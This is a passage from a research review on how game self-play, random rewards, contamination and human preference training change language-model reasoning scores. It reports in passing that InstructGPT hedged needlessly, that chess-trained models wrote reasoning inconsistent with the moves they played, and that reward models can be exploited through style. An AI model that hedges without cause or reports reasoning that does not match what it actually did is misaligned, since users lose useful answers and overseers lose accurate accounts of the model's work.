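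The lead also depends on how many tokens the policies may write. The mathematics policy scored higher with limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, but the difference at about 16,000 was too small to be conclusive. On pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, the mathematics policy was slightly ahead even at the longest limit (74.74% to 74.19%), though this difference is also inconclusive.

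Both training sets had 100 items, but the games produced new positions throughout training, whereas the mathematics problems stayed the same. The mathematics policy's training reward rose quickly and then levelled off, so it may have run out of useful problems. A larger set of problems might have put it ahead. The experiment still shows that training on games can compete with training on a small set of mathematics problems, which is useful to a developer who has few mathematics problems with reliable answers.

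Shorter answers may account for part of the games policy's improvement over the untrained model. The longest limit cut off 22.6% of the untrained model's answers and 6.5% of the games policy's, and the average answer fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. A model that writes less unnecessary text can finish more problems without having learned a new way to solve them. However, training on mathematics and code also reduced the share of answers cut off, so fewer cutoffs alone can't explain why the games policy did better than the models trained on those subjects.

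With an 8,000-token limit, accuracy on the 23 Reasoning Gym tasks outside its games category rose from 48.5% to 58.1%, so the gain did not come only from that category.

Harder tests of mathematics and coding showed no clear gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the model four attempts at each of 183 problems from MathArena, which collects problems from recent mathematics competitions. Accuracy was 78.55% before training on games and 78.42% afterwards, with a 95% interval for the change from −2.5 to +2.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs and other issues from real software projects, the model solved 48 of 500 tasks before the training and 36 afterwards. On 576 tasks from a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, it solved 46 before and 51 afterwards. Both of these changes could be due to chance. The results give no sign that learning to act in a changing game helps a model edit and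 test code over many turns.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on two tasks with 36,000 examples of each. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The trained model's average gain on three mathematics benchmarks with pictures was larger than that of MM-Eureka, a model trained by reinforcement learning on a large set of mathematics problems. The trained model also kept its general ability to interpret images, which models specialized in mathematics often lose.

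This is evidence for training on game positions, but not for self-play. The Snake examples came from games between two snakes controlled by a separate small network. The language model saw one position at a time and was rewarded for correctly naming a best move and a worst move, regardless of who won the match. *Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) moves further from self-play by using the program code of games to generate reasoning data for models that process images.

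Xie and colleagues stress that the model never saw equations or worked solutions during training. But their Snake prompts included mathematical advice from GPT-4o, such as to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. They found that such instructions contributed to the gains in visual mathematics. The model was therefore practising some arithmetic with coordinates as it played.

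### Tasks that resemble the games gain most

The largest gains tend to come on tasks that call for the same operations as the games. When Li and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B-Base from their generated games, its scores rose by different amounts in four areas:

- Logical reasoning rose by 28.5 points. The tasks include putting objects in order from a list of clues and working out who is telling the truth.
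- Spatial reasoning and tracking rose by 18.9 points. In one task, people repeatedly swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what.
- Mathematics rose by 13.2 points.
- Knowledge, measured by MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, rose by 6.7 points.

Self-play then added another 6.5 points in logical reasoning, the largest gain in any area. Keeping track of a board or ruling out cards an opponent might hold plausibly exercises the same skills.

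Creus Castanyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with games drawn as grids of characters. With answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, the largest Reasoning Gym gain was 14.7 points in ARC, a category where the solver infers a rule that changes one grid into another. The games category gained 12.2 points and graph problems 8.7. Algebra gained 8.2 points, which is harder to explain by resemblance to the training games. Geometry gained only 2.7, even though the training games were full of spatial layouts.

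Of the two tasks that Xie and colleagues used, Snake helped more with questions about two-dimensional coordinates, and Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. The model's combined score on seven Atari games it had never seen also rose, from 1,253 before training to 2,251 after. But that total adds up scores from games with very different scales. About 70% of the increase came from Ms. Pac-Man, while the score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

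Yuan and colleagues found clearer gains with several agents than with one, which may also be because debating or cooperating over several turns is more like the two-player games used in training than answering a single question is. They sorted the debate system's failures on GPQA-Diamond by cause and found the largest reduction, 11.5%, in coordination failures, such as ignoring another agent's argument or drifting away from the task.

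Yuan and colleagues also argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate while cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. Their evidence is mixed. The models trained on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker beat the Mini Hanabi model in the debate system, but the Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi models tied at 81.54 in the cooperative system. When they removed Mini Hanabi from the three-game training, the cooperative score fell by 1.8 points and the debate score by 0.7. The larger drop in the cooperative score supports their view, but the difference is small for a comparison of single scores.

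Liu and colleagues looked for similarities between the reasoning in games and in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions for three habits. Late in training, working through separate cases appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and looking for patterns appeared in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. Calculating expected values was common in games (78%) but much less common in mathematics (28%), unsurprisingly, since few mathematics problems involve chance.

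These figures show that the habits occur in both settings, but not that the games taught them or that they produced the right answers. Reasoning can fit one of the labels and still be faulty, as in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. The trained model has to average an expression over all the ways of arranging six numbers, and it finds the average of a product by multiplying the separate averages. That is valid for independent quantities, but two numbers from different places in the same arrangement are not independent, so the shortcut is wrong unless all six numbers are equal.

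Resemblance is also a poor explanation for the broad gains of Liu and colleagues' base models. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 11.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but playing tic-tac-toe and poker can't have taught it law or chemistry. It must have become better at using what it had learned in pretraining or at giving its answers in a usable form.

### More kinds of games, not just more play

Li and colleagues tested whether variety helps by changing the number of game families while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Distillation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score to 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23, with the largest increase between four and eight. They repeated the test with three random selections of families at each size, which makes the trend more reliable than a comparison of two single runs.

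By contrast, with all 29 families, adding more examples of the teacher's play raised the average from 57.0 to 62.3 up to about 1,000 examples and had almost no effect after that. This was distillation, however, and a policy that learns by self-play may need many more games because it has to find good moves for itself.

The content of the games seems to matter as well as their number. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, four randomly chosen families gave a lower average than the three original games (59.1 against 60.6). In the same comparison, the generated games beat the original three by 6.1 points in mathematics but did slightly worse in logic and tracking. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games use arithmetic to determine the winner. This is a good explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the games contain no mathematics at all.

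Training on several games instead of one helped less in the other studies. Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4 with Kuhn poker alone and to 44.5 with all three games, so one game produced about 90% of the gain. Xie and colleagues found that training on Snake and Rotation together worked better than training on either one. In Yuan and colleagues' study, training on three games gave the best averages in both multi-agent systems, but training on only tic-tac-toe did slightly better when the model worked alone (63.5 against 62.8).

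This evidence favours adding a few games that require new kinds of reasoning to a training set before adding many more plays of the old ones. It also helps to hold out some benchmarks very unlike the games, such as software tasks or competition mathematics, because an average made up mostly of logic puzzles could rise sharply while scores on those benchmarks stay the same.

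## Ruling out other explanations for a gain

Scores can rise after training on games for reasons other than better reasoning. The model may have learned to format its answers correctly, or the training may have helped it recall test questions from its pretraining data. Some models improve even when the reward is random. Researchers can test these explanations by repeating the training with one part removed or changed.

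### Learning to finish and box an answer

Grading software typically looks for the final answer inside a box and counts anything else as wrong. A base model may keep generating text until it runs out of tokens, or leave out the box, so it can gain points just by learning to stop and box its answer. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only how answers are extracted can shift scores by up to 10 points on MATH, the larger benchmark that MATH-500 is drawn from. The best average gain in Liu and colleagues' self-play study was about the same size.

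Li and colleagues tested this explanation with a format control. They took the records of game play that they used for distillation, deleted the reasoning and kept only the boxed moves. They then trained the same models on these records with the same settings. The scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent, were:

| | Untrained | Trained on bare moves | Trained on moves with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
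| Average of 13 benchmarks | 45.5 | 28.8 | 62.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.2 | 21.1 | 79.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Putting three objects in order | 51.1 | 64.0 | 95.4 |

Training on bare moves taught the model to answer without reasoning first. It started a boxed answer within the first 32 characters in 99.9% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. Three larger models lost even more, between 34.6 and 40.2 points on average, and more than two thirds of their answers to benchmark questions contained the square brackets used for game moves.

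The control shows that boxed moves alone don't account for the rise to 62.5. But because its training also removed the reasoning, it doesn't show how much the model would gain if it reasoned as before and learned only to finish and box the result. The last two rows suggest that presentation matters. With bare answers, the model gained 12.9 points on putting objects in order, so the untrained model must have been losing points it could have earned just by naming an option. On GPQA-Diamond, bare answers scored within one point of the full method, although a difference of a few points on 198 questions could be chance.

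A more informative control would keep the reasoning and reward any boxed answer, right or wrong. Li and colleagues' control also applies only to distillation, so it does not show how much of the gain from self-play comes from format.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker both against itself and against a fixed Gemini model. They ran this comparison for another purpose, but it helps test whether learning the answer format explains the gain from self-play. Both policies had to answer in the same format, so learning the format alone should have helped both.

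| | Untrained | Trained against Gemini | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 benchmarks | 34.0 | 33.4 | 43.4 |
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 42.4 | 29.8 | 61.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 55.5 | 57.7 |

The mathematics scores fell with the fixed opponent and rose with self-play, so format is a poor explanation for the gain in mathematics. But on MMLU-Pro, the policy trained against Gemini gained 8.3 points, about four fifths of what self-play added, so much of the improvement on that benchmark doesn't depend on self-play. The prompts complicate the comparison, because the untrained model saw worked examples for MMLU-Pro and the trained ones did not. A policy trained against a fixed Mistral model lost points on MMLU-Pro, so the gain from training against a fixed opponent is not consistent.

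The prompt can also make the starting score too low. Chat models are trained to use a template, a set of markers around the user's question and the model's reply, but base models haven't learned to use one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official template sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. A study should therefore report the base model's score under the prompt that works best for it.

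### Rewards that ignore the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Other model families gained little from random rewards. Someone who had trained Qwen only with rewards for correct answers might have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to those rewards being correct.

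In the basic policy gradient, a random reward has no effect on average. The advantage $A$ doesn't depend on the output, so the expected update splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Subtracting the group's mean makes the first factor, the average advantage, zero. The second factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. A single run can still drift far by chance, and practical algorithms add a rule that breaks the symmetry.

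That rule is clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit the size of an update. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its old value, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further in the same direction. Under random rewards, a token that has risen past the limit gets only downward pushes, and one that has fallen past it gets only upward pushes. Wu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because $0.85\times1.2=1.02$, which is more than 1. Clipping can therefore leave it with only upward pushes but never with only downward ones, so on average it becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and tends to stay between them.

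On this account, random rewards make a model's most confident outputs even more likely. Accuracy then improves only if those outputs are usually right.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's confident outputs are often right on MATH-500 because the model saw the questions and answers in pretraining, a problem known as contamination. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

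| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, many of which nobody could solve without the missing text. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, the figure was only 2.0%.

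Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that Qwen can't have seen. Their RandomCalculation program joins integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into arithmetic expressions of a chosen length. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. The answers run to many decimal places, so a model hardly ever matches one exactly. The reward therefore depends on how close the model's answer $a$ comes to the correct answer $b$:

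$$r=1-0.5\cdot\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model writes 50.4, the reward is $1-0.2-0.004$, or about 0.80.

With this reward, Qwen improved steadily, and its average reward eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Reversing the reward quickly ruined the model.

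The experiment is good evidence that contamination enlarged Qwen's gains on MATH-500. It is weaker evidence that contamination was the only cause, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its problems have almost no words to interpret, and models are seldom confident about the digits of a long calculation, so clipping would have little to amplify even in a model that had memorised nothing.

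How much this affects the game studies depends on their benchmarks. Self-play on three games raised the scores of Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 4.8 points on MATH-500, 7.1 on AIME 2025 and 13.2 on Minerva Math. If the training had mainly helped the model recall memorised questions, the gain on MATH-500 should have been the largest, but it was the smallest. This argument is limited because the model already scored 73.4% on MATH-500 and had less room to improve there. The completion rates above are also for Qwen2.5, although Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3.

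Reasoning Gym protects better against memorisation, because its programs can generate new problems for each test. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that game training raised scores on it by about seven points, a gain that can't come from memorised questions. Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 8.0 points for Octothinker, a model from the Llama family, which also counts against an explanation that applies only to Qwen.

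### Competing accounts of the random-reward gains

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the contamination account with evidence from inside the network. During training on incorrect rewards, the probability Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to the MATH-500 answers rose, but the probability it assigned to the full text of question and answer fell. Both probabilities fell for Llama and for OLMo, an openly documented model family.

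Yan and colleagues also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the newly correct answers. The results suggest that the model retrieves memorised answers in layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons in that region up or down strengthened or weakened the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. On the uncontaminated LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was getting better at laying out its solutions.

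In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject contamination as a full explanation because they also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. They find that the clipping bias is too weak to teach the model anything useful, though it does make outputs less varied. They propose instead that random rewards harm a more accurate model less, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

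A test in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that proposal. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to a more selective mix of data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier version scored 2.5% and the later one 13.5%. Both versions then trained on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

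| Who wrote the answers | Earlier version learns | Later version learns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more in both rows, even though both learners were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers. The learner's state must therefore matter, as well as the quality of the answers. Memorised solutions can't explain the gains either, because the problems were new.

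Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later version on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to make the model behave as it would on a real problem, and chance rewards can then reinforce that behaviour.

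The paper emphasises its best runs, including one that reached 80.0%. The 16 runs in that group gained only 4.5 points on average, and choosing the best run by its accuracy uses information about correct answers, which a random reward is supposed to exclude. The averages are safer evidence, and they still show that random rewards can help without contamination.

In the matching control for a game study, the policy plays as usual, but a coin toss decides which player gets +1 and which gets −1. If mathematics scores rise almost as much as they do when real results decide the reward, then rewarding wins contributed little to the gain. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a run.

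Liu and colleagues argue that the weak results against fixed opponents already count against a random-reward effect. This is reasonable evidence, since those policies started from the same model and played the same game. But rewards from coin tosses would vary from the start, while the rewards of a policy that keeps losing to a strong opponent don't.

### Do reasoning habits carry over from games?

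Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to habits, such as working through cases, that the model learns in self-play and then applies to mathematics. As evidence, they used GPT-4.1 to count three such habits in games and mathematics solutions. All three became more common between the start and end of training, while mathematics scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

Two things can rise together during training without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues sampled only games of Kuhn poker, mainly ones the model won, so the sample can't show whether the habits helped it win. They also conclude that case analysis transfers almost perfectly, since it is about equally common in games and in math solutions. But the two rates would also be similar if the model had learned the habit from mathematics texts in pretraining, or if training had made all its reasoning longer and tidier.

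The instructions to GPT-4.1 make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues first told it to look for recurring patterns without deciding on them beforehand. In the prompt for the comparison, however, they stated that patterns found in both settings "show transfer" and asked why certain patterns transfer well. In a later prompt, they asked for the clearest examples of transfer. These prompts gave GPT-4.1 no reason to conclude that there was no transfer.

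Liu and colleagues also overlook mistakes in one of their published examples of case analysis. The problem asks for ages in the history of the universe, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The final model splits its answer into three cases, and Liu and colleagues mark them all as correct. But two of the rounded values, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten.

Comparing policies with different training would be a better test. The policies that played Kuhn poker against fixed opponents didn't improve in mathematics overall. If their games contain as much case analysis as the self-play games, the habit can't explain the difference in mathematics. Researchers could also remove winning games that use case analysis from the training data and see whether the gain in mathematics shrinks.

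### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

A model can raise its accuracy by learning to solve new problems or by solving more consistently those it could already solve sometimes. Pass@k helps to separate the two. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 60% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 95% of the time and never solves the harder one. The averages are:

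| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 59% | 93% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the original when each gets one attempt at a problem, but much worse when each gets a hundred. A user who needs one good answer would prefer the trained model, even though it can solve fewer problems overall.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that training on verifiable rewards is largely limited in this way, because the policy learns only from outputs it already produces. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective has the same limit. It multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

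A language model gives almost every output a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit depends on how often training samples a rare solution. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates, with 512 problems per update and 16 attempts at each. Each problem therefore got about 34 attempts on average, so a solution that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts had about a 0.3% chance of appearing.

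Their results, from October 2026, do not support a fixed limit in either direction. The most common pattern, as in the example above, was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics raised both scores on BoxNet, a planning task from Reasoning Gym that the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose by 6.1 points, to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose by 17 points, to 51%. With a Gemma model, pass@1024 on BoxNet rose although pass@1 fell. On programming problems from CodeContests, Qwen's pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code as well as mathematics.

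A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A drop in pass@1024 on such tests may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. Tasks whose answers are hard to guess reduce this problem.

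Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training. For each of 240 questions, they had a language model sort 16 answers from before training and 16 from after by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. Training lowered the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method.

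That 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Repeating the comparison with several hundred base answers would be a much better test.

Cheng and colleagues propose a model of training in which no new strategy is needed for scores to rise on unfamiliar tasks. The policy first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. Training on problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$ changes the choice of strategy on a new problem $x'$ like this:

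$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

$\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ units of training, and $c(x',x_i)$ measures how similarly the model treats the new problem $x'$ and the training problem $x_i$. Suppose there is one training problem, with $c=1$, and training raises the share of attempts on it that use case analysis from 20% to 60% and lowers the share that use direct algebra from 80% to 40%, so the factors are 3 and 0.5. If the model initially used case analysis on 10% of attempts at the new problem and algebra on 90%, after normalization it now uses them on 40% and 60%. Accuracy goes up if the new problem calls for case analysis and down if it calls for algebra.

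This makes Liu and colleagues' explanation more precise. Training on poker could make a model use case analysis more often in mathematics without teaching it how, as long as the model represents the two kinds of problem in similar ways. This would also explain why game training can lower some scores. The derivation assumes a simplified policy and training problems that don't overlap, and Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics and code, not games, so it is still a hypothesis that the derivation applies to games.

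Another result from Liu and colleagues points the same way. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, with and without self-play:

| Training | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 47.9 |

Training on games added 10.5 points to the untrained model's score but only 1.9 to the score of the model already trained on mathematics. If the two kinds of training taught separate skills, games should have improved both models by more similar amounts. The difference suggests that both kinds of training mostly bring out the same ability, though gains are also harder to make from a higher starting score. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report pass@k at large $k$, only averages over repeated attempts, so their results can't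 show which explanation is right.

### Evidence from chess

Chess allows a closer look at what reinforcement learning adds, because engines can judge every move. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models with a chess network's estimate of how good each move was. This often worked better than a reward based only on whether the move was right or wrong, but all the models levelled off far below expert play. Hwang and colleagues found evidence that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning alone may not make up for it.

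A 2026 scaling law supports this view. It links a chess model's results after reinforcement learning to its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To the extent that such a law holds, a developer can predict much of the final result before reinforcement learning begins. This is another reason to expect results for small games to differ between base models.

In another chess result from 2026, training models to predict the best move led to reasoning inconsistent with the move they played. Careful case analysis in a trace may therefore have had little to do with the answer that follows it, which is a further reason not to rely on labelled traces to explain a gain in mathematics.

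### Controls for a credible claim

None of the game studies covered here ran every control needed to rule out other explanations. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested on newly generated problems and gave mathematics and code the same number of updates as games, but they trained only once on each. Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds and averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain their 10-point gain. The table lists the controls in the two largest self-play comparisons.

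| Control | Explanation it tests | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the answer format while keeping the model's own reasoning | Learning to finish and box answers | No; fixed opponents give indirect evidence | No; their control removed the reasoning |
| Decide the winner by coin toss | Any reward would have worked | No | No |
| Test on new or newly generated problems | Memorised questions | Partly, with AIME 2025 | No |
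| Train on other tasks instead of games | Any reasoning practice would have worked | Yes, with mathematics problems | Yes, for distillation |
| Use several model families | A quirk of Qwen | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the training with new random seeds | Luck in one run | Yes, three seeds for one model | Not for self-play |
| Report pass@k for large $k$ on answers that are hard to guess | More reliable use of old ability | No | No |
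| Remove a reasoning habit from the training games | The habit isn't what transfers | No | No |

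## What training on human preferences does to reasoning

The first measurements of how human feedback affects a model's other abilities used standard benchmarks, and scores fell on several of them. Those results are from 2022, before models wrote long reasoning traces, so they need to be read alongside newer experiments.

### The alignment tax

When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences, its scores fell on several public benchmarks. They used the term "alignment tax" for losses in other abilities caused by making a model do what people want, and worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use unaligned models. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt for most questions.

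| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Preference training | Preference training plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage, often with counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD 2 (finding an answer in a passage, or reporting that it isn't there) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
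| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column is the remedy. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also kept training the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual preference objective with its KL penalty. The second rewards the policy for giving high probability to pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 27.8 worked for all the model sizes tested. The second term doubled the training time but hardly changed how much the contractors liked the answers.

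A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default on their smallest model, performance on DROP and SQuAD still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing.

The remedy seems less complete when the models see no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the model with the remedy scored 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so the preference reward is probably not the main cause of the decline. The main cause may be answer format, since DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, and a model that has learned to answer in full sentences loses points for the extra words.

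These benchmarks mostly test reading, and the models answered them without a reasoning trace. The alignment tax is therefore good evidence that preference training can damage skills it doesn't reward, but weak evidence about how it affects long reasoning.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%, though scores on individual exams moved in both directions. On average, then, there was no alignment tax and no gain in reasoning. Multiple-choice exams are a limited test, however, because a model can pick the right option without being able to carry out a long derivation.

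Calibration did get worse. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its calibration error is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0=0.10$.

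The solution to the preference objective suggests how such an error can arise. If a model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, the reward model scores the first one 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises the first option's probability to 92%. The model becomes more likely to write the option that the reward model favours without learning anything new about which option is true.

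Training on human preferences damages a model's token probabilities more than its ability to report its own uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. Well-calibrated confidence isn't always useful, though. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

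### Why preferences are a weak signal about long reasoning

A rater sees a finished answer and makes one choice, so the reward doesn't identify which steps were good or bad. The rater may also be unable to check the steps. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, which keeps bad labels out of the data but leaves the hardest problems unlabeled. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler.

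A small model shows when such labels start to teach the wrong thing. Take two solutions, one correct and one with a hidden mistake. The rater finds the mistake with probability $q$ and otherwise judges by style, choosing the flawed solution with probability $s$. The chance of choosing the correct solution is

$$q+(1-q)(1-s)$$

If the flawed solution is better written, so that $s$ is 0.7, and the rater finds one mistake in five, the rater will choose the correct solution 44% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices would give the flawed solution the higher score. Raters would have to find at least 29% of the mistakes for the correct solution to score higher.

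Instructions to raters can also have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily. For example, its answer to a question about what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Newer reward models also give higher scores for style. Bhaskar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one, and its answers grew by an average of 166 words and almost seven bullet points. The same training lowered its score on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as avoiding commas, from 50.5 to 36.8. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer obeys such a rule, though a few lines of code could check it. Aggarwal and colleagues note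 that an ordinary reward model scores an answer without first reasoning about it, which makes the model easier to exploit and less useful on complex problems.

### Paying people to check each step

People can give feedback on the individual steps of a solution instead of choosing between finished answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected such feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a base model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After the researchers removed about a fifth of the data for quality, 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions remained.

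Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether each solution reached the right final answer. The policy wrote 96 solutions to each test question, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The table gives two error rates in per cent. The last column shows the percentage of solutions with the right final answer that have at least one wrong step.

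| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Right answer, flawed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model from final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model from final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
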